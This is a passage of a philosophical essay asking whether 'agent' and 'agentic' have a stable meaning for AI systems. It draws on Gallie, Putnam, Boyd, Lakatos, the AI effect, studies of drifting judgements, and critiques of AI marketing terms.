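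On a similar view, something is an agent if it has enough of a cluster of traits, none of which is necessary. Suppose the traits are acting on an environment over time, learning from experience, starting work unprompted, forming sub-goals and communicating in language, and any three are enough. The robot vacuum has the first three. The coding agent acts over time, forms sub-goals and communicates in language. Both are agents, although the only trait they share is acting over time. The light switch has at most two of the traits, so it is not an agent.

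This describes well how people compare AI systems with humans and animals, and it suggests listing the traits of agency instead of looking for a single essence. But the list doesn't determine how many traits are enough. Of the 32 possible combinations, 16 contain at least three traits and only six contain at least four. If we require four, the vacuum no longer qualifies, and the coding agent qualifies only if reading the record of its own earlier steps counts as learning from experience.

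The threshold matters a lot for AI systems because they can have almost any combination of the traits. Counting the traits also treats them as equally important, though people may weigh them differently. A company worried about accidents may care most about what a system can do without supervision, while a philosopher interested in responsibility may care little whether it starts work unprompted.

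### Is agency essentially contested?

The argument about agency may never be resolved. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, proposed that some disputes about the proper use of a word are endless and yet reasonable. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or judges, where the champions are whichever team plays best. One team concentrates on speed and another on direction, and both learned their style from the same admired team of the past. Each team's supporters have good reasons for calling it the true champions, and no general principle could decide between them.

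Gallie thought that art, democracy, social justice and the idea of a Christian life came close to this pattern. Some people judge democracy mainly by the power to remove a government, others by equal access to office, and others by active participation. He set out seven conditions for the pattern, and agency meets some of them much more fully than others.

| Gallie's condition | Does agency meet it? |
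|---|---|
| The concept credits someone with a valued achievement | In part. "Agent" is no compliment to a thermostat, but people value their own agency and companies advertise "agentic" products |
| The achievement is complex | Yes. It can involve perceiving, planning, learning and acting |
| People can rank its parts differently | Yes. Maes stressed direct contact with an environment, and Davidson stressed reasons |
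| It can change with circumstances in unpredictable ways | Yes. Tools in a loop are one example |
| Each side knowingly defends its use against the others | Sometimes. Franklin and Graesser did, but someone who merely stipulates a definition need not |
| All sides accept the authority of an original exemplar | Doubtful. Adult humans play this role for many philosophers, but not for Russell and Norvig |
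| Competition between the sides helps to develop what the exemplar achieved | Hardly. It may improve definitions, but it does not make anyone better at acting |

The last two conditions matter most here because Gallie added them to distinguish essentially contested concepts from confused ones, where people use one word for two things and need only separate them. Agency fits these two conditions least well, so much of the dispute could be confusion. If so, the remedy is to use a different word for each meaning instead of continuing to argue over one word.

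A defender of Gallie could object that this does not apply to the whole dispute, and would have a point about the question of who can answer for an action. Most people start that discussion from the same exemplar, the responsible adult, and value being such an agent. "Responsible agent" is therefore a better candidate for an essentially contested concept than "agent". Treating it as one would encourage each side to take the other's reasons seriously, but a court has to decide its cases even if the argument never ends.

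Gallie also suspected that no "purely naturalistic concept" would meet the second, third and fourth conditions. He reasoned that when people are only describing facts, it would be absurd to insist on one ranking of the parts without some special reason. Agency meets all three conditions, so on his view it probably includes an element of praise. But people can also have practical reasons to prefer a ranking. A safety team and a product team may rank the parts of agency differently because they have different jobs, even if neither is praising anything.

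### "Agentic" compared with what?

Some apparent changes in the boundary may come from the grammar of adjectives. "Tall" is a gradable adjective, since things can be more or less tall, and whether something counts as tall depends on a comparison class. In an example from the linguist Kennedy's *Vagueness and Comparison*, the Eiffel Tower is tall for a building in Paris but not tall compared to the Sears Tower. Roughly, *x* is tall for a class *C* if its height reaches a standard that depends on *C*. The standard changes with the class, but the rule stays the same.

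"Agentic" may work similarly. Suppose people called three different systems "agentic" in 1997, 2023 and 2026, and we could measure agency on a single scale. The scores here are invented.

| Year | System | Compared with | Its score | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | A program that sorts email overnight | Payroll programs and other ordinary software | 2 | 1 |
| 2023 | A language model with web search and code execution | Chatbots that only answer questions | 5 | 4 |
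| 2026 | A coding agent that works for a day | Other language models with tools | 9 | 8 |

All three statements are true, and "agentic" means the same thing in each. It would also be true to say in 2026 that the email program is not agentic, because its score of 2 is well below 8. That is consistent with the statement from 1997, just as a boy can be tall for a six-year-old and short for a basketball player.

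Kennedy also distinguishes explicit comparisons, such as "taller than", from comparisons that use the plain adjective, such as "tall compared to". A tiny difference in height is enough to make one person taller than another, but we are reluctant to call someone tall compared to a person of nearly the same height. Similarly, the engineer's machine may be slightly more agentic than it was yesterday, but few people would call it agentic compared to yesterday's version. This helps explain why no single change in the series seems to create an agent.

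Naming the comparison class, as in "agentic for a coding tool in 2026", would clear up many arguments about advertising, but it has limits. "Agent" is a noun, and nobody calls a system "very agent". Willison excludes a thermostat because it lacks something his definition requires, not because of how it compares with newer products. Some gradable adjectives don't depend on a comparison class either. A shirt is wet if it has some water on it, however wet other shirts are. If "agentic" means "having at least some agency", it is more like "wet" than "tall", and the email program was as agentic in 2026 as in 1997.

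How agentic a system seems compared with others is also a poor guide to what it can do to people. A program that could delete a hospital's records in 2023 can still delete them in 2026, even if it no longer seems agentic next to newer programs.

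## Does revision change the concept or only our knowledge?

Franklin and Graesser rejected the 1995 textbook definition of an agent because it covered every program. They may have come to understand agents better, as chemists came to understand water better after 1750. If so, their own definition could be right or wrong, and later research might show which. Or they may have started using the word "agent" for something else, in which case we can judge their definition only by how useful it is.

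### Water in 1750

In 1750, nobody knew that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen. People recognised it as the clear liquid that fills lakes and falls as rain. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, argued that their word "water" applied to the same stuff as ours, H₂O. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750, an English speaker on Earth and a duplicate on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts about the liquids around them. Putnam held that "water" still meant H₂O for one and XYZ for the other. This view is a form of externalism, because the meaning of the word depends partly on things outside the speaker's head.

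Suppose someone points to a glass and says "this is water". On Putnam's account, they mean whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, provided it is also the same liquid as most of what their community has called water. If the glass turns out to contain gin, they will withdraw the definition. Scientists may take a long time to find out which liquids are the same. An English speaker who met XYZ in 1750 might have called it water, and would have been mistaken. A century later, chemists could have corrected the mistake without changing the meaning of the word. Saul Kripke held a similar view, on which "water" refers to the same substance even when we talk about imaginary worlds where something else fills the lakes.

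Putnam was arguing against philosophers such as Rudolf Carnap, who held that the concept behind a word ideally gives us a way to recognise what the word applies to. On that view, adopting new criteria means adopting a new concept, so the chemists of 1850 replaced a concept of water based on look and taste with one based on composition, rather than correcting their ancestors about water. This fits the fact that XYZ would have passed every test for water that anyone had in 1750. Putnam's famous verdict on Twin Earth is also open to question. He later distanced himself from Kripke's claim that kinds have essences, and *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that he could not support the verdict without that claim.

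### Urea, Pluto and the thermometer

Chemists in the early 19th century called a substance organic if it came from a living thing, and many believed that only living things could produce such substances. In 1828 the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler tried to make ammonium cyanate and got urea, which chemists already knew from urine. This did not immediately refute the belief, partly because chemists then made cyanates from animal remains such as blood and horn. But more syntheses followed, and by the 1860s chemists were defining organic chemistry as the chemistry of carbon compounds.

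Chemists used to call a substance organic because of where it came from, and now they do so because of what it contains. Sugar, alcohol and urea were organic under both definitions. The word now also covers plastics that no organism has ever made, but not the calcium carbonate in an oyster's shell, because chemists conventionally leave carbonates out. Wöhler discovered that he could make urea without a kidney, and chemists then decided what to do about the word. They could have kept the old definition, but then urea from a kidney would have been organic and identical urea from a flask would not.

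Astronomers decided more openly what counts as a planet. In 2005 they announced the discovery of Eris, an icy body beyond Neptune about as big as Pluto, which made it hard to justify calling Pluto a planet but not Eris. In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet in our solar system must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. An earlier draft without that condition would have given the solar system 12 planets, including Pluto, Eris and the asteroid Ceres.

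When astronomers changed the definition of "planet", Pluto stopped counting as one, although Pluto had not changed and the other eight planets kept their status. They chose the definition by a vote, but the boundary follows a real gap. Each of the eight planets has far more mass than everything else near its orbit, excluding its moons, whereas Pluto shares its region with many similar bodies. Astronomers discovered this gap, then decided that it mattered more than the difference between round and irregular bodies. A follower of Putnam could say that Pluto had never been a planet, while a follower of Carnap could say that "planet" had a new meaning, and no observation of Pluto would show which of them was right.

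Temperature is the best example of people learning more about the same thing as they revised its definition. They began with sensations of hot and cold. The first instruments had no numbered scale, only a fluid that rose or fell, and people trusted them because the movement broadly agreed with those sensations. Then they used the instruments to correct the sensations. Lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold water, but the instrument gives the same reading each time.

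Assigning numbers to temperature created a new difficulty. Instrument makers could mark the freezing and boiling points of water and divide the space between them evenly, but different fluids then gave different readings. When a mercury thermometer reads 50 degrees, one filled with water reads about 26. To find out which fluid expands evenly as the temperature rises, we would seem to need to know the temperature already. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault asked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Air thermometers agreed more closely than mercury ones, whose readings varied with the glass. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through the work an ideal heat engine can get from heat, and physicists used his definition to correct the gas thermometers.

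The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration" in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Researchers start with a standard they know is imperfect, get results with it, and use those results to improve the standard. The instruments and the definition of temperature both changed, but the rough ordering stayed fixed, since boiling water was hotter than ice at every stage. Researchers alternated between making discoveries and making decisions, and each decision was open to criticism if later results did not fit together.

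Researchers could try this with agency. They would need a measure that broadly matches our judgements about people and animals, to give them some reason to trust it when it contradicts our judgements about machines. They would also need several measures that converge as each improves. The definitions from the 1990s did not converge, and the disagreement over thermostats did not lead anyone to a result that could correct the others.

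### What are the samples of agency?

Sims (2019), in *The essence of agency is discovered, not defined*, argues that the concept of an agent works the way Putnam described. Early in development, before a child can define anything, a mechanism in the mind picks out agents directly. The adult concept still refers to whatever that mechanism picked out. Sims concludes that Davidson's kind of analysis is the wrong approach to action, and that philosophers should look to the empirical sciences to find out what agents are.

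The mechanism can misclassify things. For example, in 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made an animation of simple moving shapes, which people tend to see as characters with aims. Sims replies that the concept could still get its reference from the cases the mechanism classifies correctly.

But then it matters what "correctly" means. The people and pets that a child meets all pursue goals, but they are also alive and have nervous systems. A coding agent is the same kind of thing as these samples if the kind is "things that pursue goals", but not if it is "living things that pursue goals". The samples don't determine which kind is meant, because both descriptions fit all of them.

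Samples may also lack a common nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives the example of jade, which many people might think is one mineral but is two.

Putnam's account also requires people who can tell what a word applies to. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still meant elms because he could rely on people who knew the difference, an arrangement he called the division of linguistic labour. With "agent", we do not know whom to rely on. An engineer, a biologist and a philosopher of action are all experts on something the word covers, but they give different answers about the same machine.

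### Traits that hold together

The philosopher Richard Boyd developed an account of kinds that doesn't require one hidden essence. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), which applies the account to general intelligence, describes such kinds as having fuzzy boundaries and properties that tend to occur together because causal mechanisms keep them together. Biological species are the standard example. A tiger born without stripes is still a tiger, and shared ancestry and interbreeding explain why most tigers have stripes, sharp teeth and a taste for meat. This explanation justifies predictions, so someone who sees the stripes has good reason to expect the teeth. A family resemblance account, by contrast, doesn't have to explain why the traits overlap.

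Agency in animals fits this account well. Animals pursue goals, keep themselves alive, learn and have lasting desires, and these traits are connected. An animal constantly uses energy and dies if it doesn't replace it, so evolution favours animals that look for food and remember where they found it. Their desire for food lasts because they keep needing it. Chai and Railton likewise argue that agency and intelligence had to evolve together, and call the capacities involved a connected "functional kind".

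AI systems can have some of these traits without the others.

| System | Pursues goals | Keeps itself going | Learns from its own experience | Has lasting desires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot vacuum | Yes, in a simple way | No | Yes, it learns a map of the room | No |
| Chess program trained by self-play | Yes, within a game | No | In training, but usually not afterwards | No |
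| Coding agent | Yes, until the task is done | Not usually | Within a session, if reading its own record counts | Doubtful |

Engineers can divide the parts of agency among several components. *Decomposing agency*, an essay on the forms AI agents might take, distinguishes goals, planning, awareness of the situation and the means of carrying out a plan. A system might plan well for any goal a user gives it but have no goals of its own. People sometimes split agency this way too. When a doctor tries to follow the wishes of a patient in a coma, the patient supplies the goal and the doctor does the planning and acting.

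*Artificial Id* (2026) describes an experiment with a different combination of traits. Its controllers developed an adaptive drive, shaped by the consequences of their actions, without general-purpose reasoning and without being given a specific task as their objective. The paper attributes agency to the lasting process that links a population of controllers to the bodies they occupy, not to the controller that occupies a body for a while. The experiment therefore separates the traits from one another and also raises a question that doesn't arise with a dog, which is whether the thing that wants something is the same thing that acts to get it.

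A system can have one trait without having another that sounds similar. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) treats persistence in pursuing a goal, independence from human oversight and rigidity of preferences as separate dimensions. For example, a coding agent might work around obstacles all day and have no preference about anything once the session ends.

If the traits do occur separately, we can infer less from calling something an agent than we used to. Someone who watches a dog look for food can infer that it will want food tomorrow and will try not to starve, but watching a coding agent fix a bug isn't enough to infer that it will try to stay switched on. It might, but we would need separate evidence. *Subjectivity vs agency* makes a similar point about experience. The same evolutionary pressures produced both agency and experience in humans and dogs, which gives us a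 reason to infer one from the other in a dog, but not in a machine that came about in another way.

We could respond by keeping "agent" for things that have most of the traits in the cluster, so that dogs are clear cases and coding agents are marginal ones. Or we could use it for anything that pursues goals, which includes more systems but supports fewer predictions. We could also give each trait its own word and use "agent" less. We can use Boyd's account to understand the disadvantages of each option, but it doesn't determine which one we should choose.

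The traits might also come together again in AI for new reasons. A company that wants a system to run a project for months has reason to give it memory, the ability to learn and a way to recover from crashes. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, argues against Boyd that a causal mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a cluster of traits a natural kind, and that what matters is how stable the cluster is. On this view, a stable cluster in AI systems could be a kind even though its causes were commercial. Whether it was the *same* kind as agency in animals would be a separate question, perhaps more like the one about Pluto.

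### Could agency have no nature to discover?

Agency is clearly not a natural kind by some standards. One criterion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list is that there should be no smooth transition between one kind and the next. Chlorine atoms have 17 protons and argon atoms have 18, with nothing in between. The series from a light switch to a coding agent has no such gap. But this standard would also exclude a lot of biology. The philosopher John Dupré rejects it, and holds that we can classify the world into real kinds in many overlapping ways, depending on what we want to know.

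*Nature, agency, and the nature of agency* (Walden, 2018) examines a more serious argument, from the philosopher Elijah Millgram. Millgram observes that competing theories of action are different models of how to control a process, as are different styles of programming. Somebody had to invent structured programming, and it would be crazy for computer scientists to argue about which style is metaphysically necessary. Walden adds that someone who thought programs were by nature written in COBOL, an old programming language, would have misunderstood what a program is. Millgram thinks that ways of organising action are inventions too. People can change their occupations and aims, and with them the standards by which they decide what to do. He concludes that we should ask which ways of controlling action we can build, and what good they would do, instead of asking what actions are.

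This description is close to literal for AI. Engineers choose whether a system runs in a loop, what it remembers and whether it may set sub-goals. If Millgram is right, we can learn how such a system works by studying it more closely, but not whether it is *really* an agent.

Others reach a similar conclusion from how people use the word. The philosopher and theoretical biologist James DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that "agency" gets its meaning from how humans talk to one another about intentions, beliefs and deliberation, and that it is unclear how to apply it to things those concepts don't fit. Timaite and Castelle, who see agency as something people attribute to one another, add that a system's status as an agent can vary with the observer and the legal context. They also note that companies may gain from persuading the public that their models are agents, because this can shift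 blame from the developer to the model. In the online essay *Agency is not a natural kind*, SJ compares agency to personal identity as Derek Parfit understood it. Parfit thought that questions about whether someone is the same person are questions about other facts, which "same person" usefully summarises in ordinary cases. SJ thinks that "agent" similarly summarises facts about how a system makes decisions and acts on them, and that the summary may mislead us about AI.

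Walden sees a problem with any attempt to prove that agency *must* lack a fixed nature, because the proof has to start from some description of agency. Millgram's starts from the human ability to take on new aims and standards, but that ability then looks like part of the nature of human agency. Walden concludes that human agency does have a nature, but one that stays unsettled, like the nature of art. An artist can extend what counts as art only if some audience could recognise the result, and Walden thinks that new ways of living depend on other people's recognition in the same way. Walden goes further than Gallie, who wrote about contested concepts, by claiming that the kind itself is contested.

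The best reply to Millgram is that different inventions can share something that science can study. Birds, beetles and aeroplanes fly with very different wings, and the same aerodynamics explains them all. In the discussion below SJ's essay, one reader objects that agency is as useful to science as many other biological concepts, and that on W. V. Quine's view of kinds this is enough to make it a kind. Another argues that evolution makes agency a natural concept for any organism that can move, sense and handle things. Suppose that knowing the goal of a crow, a robot or a program lets us predict what it will do when we block its path. Researchers would then have discovered something these systems share, even though engineers designed two of them.

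This reply succeeds for goal-directedness, but it is much less convincing for everything else that people mean by agency, such as acting for reasons or being answerable for what one does. A pattern that comes in degrees may also have no gap at the point where we want to start calling things agents. We could therefore learn a great deal from research about what AI systems have in common with animals and still have to choose where to draw the boundary, as astronomers had to do for planets after the discovery of Eris.

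### Looking at the network

Philosophers of technology often distinguish a concept, which is what a word stands for, from people's conceptions of it, which are their current beliefs about it. On Putnam's view, chemistry changed people's conception of water but not the concept. In *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?*, Löhr (2023) asks this question about new technologies. His examples include the distinctions between person and object and between being dead and being alive. Medicine had to reconsider the second once machines could keep a body breathing after its brain had stopped working.

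Löhr proposes that we can often leave the question open. He suggests looking at the whole network of related concepts, especially the inferences people draw from one to another. Changes in those inferences can disrupt society whether or not any single concept has changed. Some conceptual changes, however, disrupt very little outside a science. *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* gives the example of biologists recognising archaea, a group of single-celled organisms, as a separate branch of life.

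We draw several inferences from calling something an "agent". If someone deleted a file, we normally infer that they wanted something, that we can ask them why, and that they can take the blame if it was a mistake. If a coding agent deleted the file, we can ask it why, but its answer may not describe what caused the deletion, and blaming it achieves little. We could say that "agent" has acquired a new meaning, or that we have discovered that some agents can't take the blame. In both cases, we have to stop inferring that something can take the blame because it is an agent.

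People still face the question Löhr sets aside when they have to apply old words. Suppose a 1990 contract makes a firm liable for whatever its "agents" do, and in 2026 the firm's coding agent deletes a customer's records. A lawyer who knows exactly which inferences have changed since 1990 still has to say whether the word in the contract covers the program.

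## When is it fair to revise a definition a machine has met?

The firm with the 1990 contract would save money if "agent" did not cover its software, and its customer would gain if it did. These motives don't show that either side is wrong about the word. But when people have a stake in a definition, we need a way to tell a good reason for revising it from an excuse. AI researchers and their critics have argued about this for decades, mostly over the word "intelligence".

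### The AI effect

AI researchers often complain that people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, which they call the AI effect. Packt's *Always one step ahead* quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler's version, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Pamela McCorduck described the effect in *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field. Daring Fireball's *The AI Effect* (2016) quotes her recollection that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied, "That's not thinking". The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that once researchers understand how a system works, people call it just computation.

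Not every example supports the complaint. Packt's example is A* search, a method of finding the shortest path through a network. It was a new AI technique in the 1960s, and game developers now treat it as an ordinary algorithm. But "AI" is partly the name of a research field, and the name can reasonably shift to newer research. The complaint is more serious when someone says an ability requires thought, then withdraws that claim after a machine acquires the ability.

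In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) listed things that people of his day said no machine could ever do. They included being kind, having initiative, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new. He suspected that people were generalising from the machines they had seen, most of which were ugly and had one narrow purpose.

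Turing's 1950 list of things machines supposedly could not do includes learning from experience and making mistakes, and machines now do both. Another item, "have initiative", is close to the pro-activeness that Wooldridge and Jennings required of agents in 1995. Enjoying strawberries and cream differs from these because it concerns what a machine feels as well as what it can do. Anyone who put "learn from experience" on the list in 1950 and now says that learning never mattered should explain why.

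### Chess and chimpanzees

Sometimes there is a good reason to revise a definition that a machine has met. In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Critics replied that Deep Blue was not intelligent because it had won by brute force, examining about 200 million positions a second.

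The critics could say that they had used skill at chess as a proxy for intelligence, not as its definition. A proxy is something easy to observe that usually accompanies something harder to observe. A person who learns to play chess well needs memory, concentration and the ability to plan, and can use them for other things. Deep Blue couldn't play checkers. It showed that chess is a poor proxy for general intelligence in machines, much as a medical test can give false positives in one group of patients. On this view, people who stopped using chess as a test of intelligence had learned something about the test.

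But the critics also have to say what chess was a proxy for. If it was a proxy for the ability to do many different things, we can test for that ability, and a system that plays chess, translates and writes software can't fail for the same reason as Deep Blue. If someone dismisses chess, then translation, then programming as proxies without saying what they stand for, it is hard to see what could change their mind.

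The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* defends the critics differently. It cites Ada Lovelace's remark, published in 1843, that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". This means that a computer can do everything we know how to order it to do, and nothing else, so we should expect it to keep performing new feats without thinking. Nobody invented this argument to explain away Deep Blue, but it is harder to apply to AlphaZero, because its engineers didn't know how to tell it which moves to play. They did tell it how to learn, but a teacher does something similar for a pupil, and we still say that the pupil thinks.

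Scientists have also revised definitions after animals met them. Many anthropologists used to define humans as the animals that make tools. In 1960, Jane Goodall watched chimpanzees in Tanzania strip the leaves from twigs and use the twigs to fish for termites. Louis Leakey, who had sent her there, replied that scientists would have to redefine "tool", redefine "man" or accept chimpanzees as human.

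Scientists accepted that chimpanzees make tools and stopped using tool-making to define humans. It would be odd to accuse them of cheating, because they could still identify humans by anatomy and ancestry, and tool-making had turned out to be a poor guide to both. We have no comparable way to check what is an agent, so someone who drops a criterion for agency has more to explain. Critics of AI often redefine "planning" instead, as Louis Leakey's first option was to redefine "tool", and say that what a program does isn't *really* planning.

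### Keeping out monsters

In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Lakatos (1963) imagined a class discussing polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The class conjectures that *V* − *E* + *F* = 2 for every polyhedron, where *V* is the number of corners, *E* the number of edges and *F* the number of faces. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. After the teacher offers a proof, a pupil called Alpha suggests a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

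Another pupil, Delta, replies that the hollow cube is a monster, not a polyhedron. Delta defines a polyhedron as a surface, which makes the hollow cube two polyhedra, one inside the other. Alpha then joins two pyramids along an edge, making a single surface for which *V* − *E* + *F* = 3. Delta responds by adding to the definition that exactly two faces must meet at every edge. Lakatos called this kind of redefinition monster-barring. Alpha eventually asks why Delta doesn't just define a polyhedron as anything for which *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. There could then be no counterexamples, but only because the theorem would be true by definition. Lakatos found many of these moves in the work of 19th-century mathematicians, one of whom had seriously suggested a version of Alpha's definition.

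Tesler's line that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet works like Alpha's definition. By that definition, no machine can show intelligence by doing something. This follows from the definition alone, so it isn't evidence about machines. We could likewise rule out machine agency by defining an agent as anything that pursues goals and isn't a machine.

Lakatos also described a better way to revise. For the proof, the teacher imagines that the polyhedron is made of thin rubber, removes one face and stretches the rest flat. This fails for a picture frame because of the tunnel through its middle, and the frame gives *V* − *E* + *F* = 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that mathematicians can respond by adding the failed condition to the theorem, so that it covers only polyhedra without tunnels. This also excludes a counterexample, but now we know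 the exclusion is needed because the proof doesn't work without it.

A few polyhedra with tunnels do give 2, which raises a further question about the new condition. Mathematicians later found a more general law. If a closed surface has *g* tunnels and no face has a hole in it, then *V* − *E* + *F* = 2 − 2*g*. The picture frame has one tunnel, so it should give 0, and it does. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) quotes Lakatos's description of a successful revision, in which the new concept turns up in the proofs of other theorems and the old counterexamples become examples of something new.

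### What the blue dots show

People can also shift a boundary without deciding to. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. They analysed data from 21 students. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, the share was 50% for the first 200 dots and then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgements hardly changed.

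The same thing happened in further experiments when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, when they asked students to be consistent, and when they also offered $10 to the five most consistent. It happened with more complex judgements too. As threatening faces became rarer, people saw more neutral faces as threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

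In the experiment more relevant to AI, blue dots became *more* common, rising from 6% to 50%, and the students then called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. Software that acts on its own has also become more common. If people judge agency as these students judged colour, a program that seemed like an agent in 1997 might not seem like one now. This would be a version of the AI effect without any prejudice against machines, but it is an extrapolation from 22 students judging the colour of dots.

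The effect also seems to depend on circumstances. Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* reviews later research in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rarer category also came to include more extreme examples. In other studies, it appeared in judgements of women's body size but not men's.

Experts' standards may shift less as cases become rarer. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 21 medical professionals and 25 novices to pick out abnormal blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. The share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%. When participants learned after each image whether they had been right, both groups became less willing to call a cell abnormal as these cells became rarer, the opposite of what happened with the dots. The professionals' standard shifted less than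 the novices'. Without this feedback, neither group's standard changed significantly.

These people had to classify one case after another, often within seconds, rather than write definitions, and the students could not look up where they had drawn the line an hour earlier. By contrast, Franklin and Graesser published their definition next to ten others, so anyone can compare them. The experiments are therefore a reason to distrust an expert's unaided impression that some program "isn't really an agent", but no reason to assume that a written revision came about in the same way. An expert can guard against this drift by applying each new definition to the same cases, such as the thermostat and the robot vacuum.

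Moving a definition's boundary is sometimes reasonable. Levari and colleagues point out that shoppers should count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but police officers should not start counting jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. In an advertisement, the standard for "agentic" can likewise shift with what is available, but it should stay more fixed when a safety rule depends on the word.

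### Pressure to widen the word

Other people want words such as "agent" and "intelligence" to cover more. Bender (2026) argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from its first use, in a funding proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth. Turing expected "thinking" to widen through ordinary use. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, recounts his prediction that by the end of the twentieth century people would readily describe computers as thinking. Developers have since encouraged this wider use through the labels they choose. For example, some language models have a "thinking" setting that makes them write more intermediate text before they answer.

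LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, call one version of this "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". Someone who glosslights uses a word with a narrow technical definition to suggest its richer everyday meaning, and can fall back on the technical definition if anyone objects. One of their examples is "agent". In everyday use, an agent deliberates, forms intentions and may be morally responsible. Google describes its AI agents as pursuing goals for users, with reasoning, planning, memory and some autonomy to make decisions. If a critic doubts that software can do all this, a company can reply that "agent" only means a program that calls tools in a loop. According to LaCroix and colleagues, glosslighting need not be deliberate, as long as people will foreseeably misunderstand the word and companies benefit when they do.

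They also argue that "agentic AI" is more a new label for old designs than a new way of working, which is only partly right. Loops that plan and act are decades old, but they now run on much newer models. A new label can't explain why OpenAI's agents got so much better at research tasks during 2026.

"Agent washing" is a simpler trick, in which a company sells an ordinary chatbot or a scripted program as an agent. In 2025 the consultancy Gartner estimated that, by its own definition, only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agentic AI actually did. An agent-washed product doesn't meet the technical definition of an agent, while a glosslighted product meets it but buyers still expect too much. A stricter technical definition could therefore help against agent washing but would do little against glosslighting.

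One reply is that technical fields routinely borrow everyday words. In physics, someone who carries a suitcase along a level street does no work on it, and nobody considers this use of "work" deceptive. LaCroix and colleagues agree that sciences normally start with everyday words and make them more precise. They also say that shared words such as "reward" and "policy" have helped ideas pass between computer science and brain research.

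They think AI is different because of its audience. Until the 1990s, they say, mostly specialists used such words, and they knew the words' limits, whereas now customers, journalists and lawmakers use them too. But Wooldridge and Jennings were already worried in 1995 that "agent" was becoming a noise term, so the change may be less sharp. Even earlier, in the 1970s, Drew McDermott objected to AI researchers giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested calling such a part G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood something. This is a good way to check a claim, but engineers would find it hard to talk to each other using such names.

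LaCroix and colleagues also count "language model", "planning" and "honesty" among their examples. If nearly every word in the field is a case of glosslighting, we learn little about any one of them from the charge. The charge is more useful when limited to people who rely on a word's rich meaning to sell something and on its thin meaning to answer objections.

### Four tests

These cases suggest four questions to ask about any revision, whether it narrows a word or widens it:

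- Is there a reason for the change that doesn't depend on the case its author wants to exclude or include?
- Do humans and animals have to meet the same condition?
- Does the new condition predict or explain anything?
- Has its author said in advance what would meet it?

The first question is about the reasons for a revision, not the motives behind it. August Möbius introduced the rule that exactly two faces must meet at every edge in 1865 because he wanted to exclude the joined pyramids, and some modern textbooks still use it. The second question exposes a problem with the argument that a program can't be an agent because we can explain it as "just computation". If that argument worked, a crab would stop being an agent once biologists could fully explain its nervous system.

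The third adapts an idea from Lakatos's later work on science. He thought a research programme was healthy if it kept predicting new facts and some of the predictions came true, as when Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet. A definition makes no predictions by itself, but people usually propose one because they think the things that meet it have something else in common. The fourth allows people to change their minds but makes it obvious when they have.

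In 1996, Franklin and Graesser narrowed "agent" to exclude payroll programs by requiring that a system's actions affect what it senses later. This requirement has a good reason unrelated to payrolls, even though the change looks like monster-barring. A system that meets it can respond to the results of what it does, so the requirement helps predict which systems can correct for a disturbance. For example, a thermostat turns the heating on if someone opens a window and the room gets cold, while a payroll program that underpays someone will do it again next month.

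Humans, dogs and bacteria have to meet the same condition, and they do. Franklin and Graesser stated it long before anyone built a coding agent, and coding agents meet it. The two even accepted thermostats as agents rather than add another clause to exclude them. Their revision does well on all four questions, although we can't use it to decide who can take the blame for a mistake.

Anthropic widened its definition of "agent" between 2024 and 2026 by dropping the condition that a model must control how it does its task. The company sells these systems, but a researcher studying usage, with nothing to sell, would probably also have a reason to make this change, because it is easier to tell from records that a model used a tool than how much control it had. The wider definition also makes it easy to say in advance which products will qualify.

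The revision does less well on the other two questions. The 2026 definition covers only AI systems, so it sets no condition for humans or animals. Without the word "AI", it might include a thermostat, depending on whether a switch counts as a tool. From the definition, we can predict that an agent can affect things outside the conversation, and so can do damage there, but not that it can plan or correct its mistakes. This is good enough for a study of how people use AI products. But a company would be glosslighting if it counted its agents by the 2026 definition and then advertised them all as directing their own work, which is how the 2024 definition described agents.

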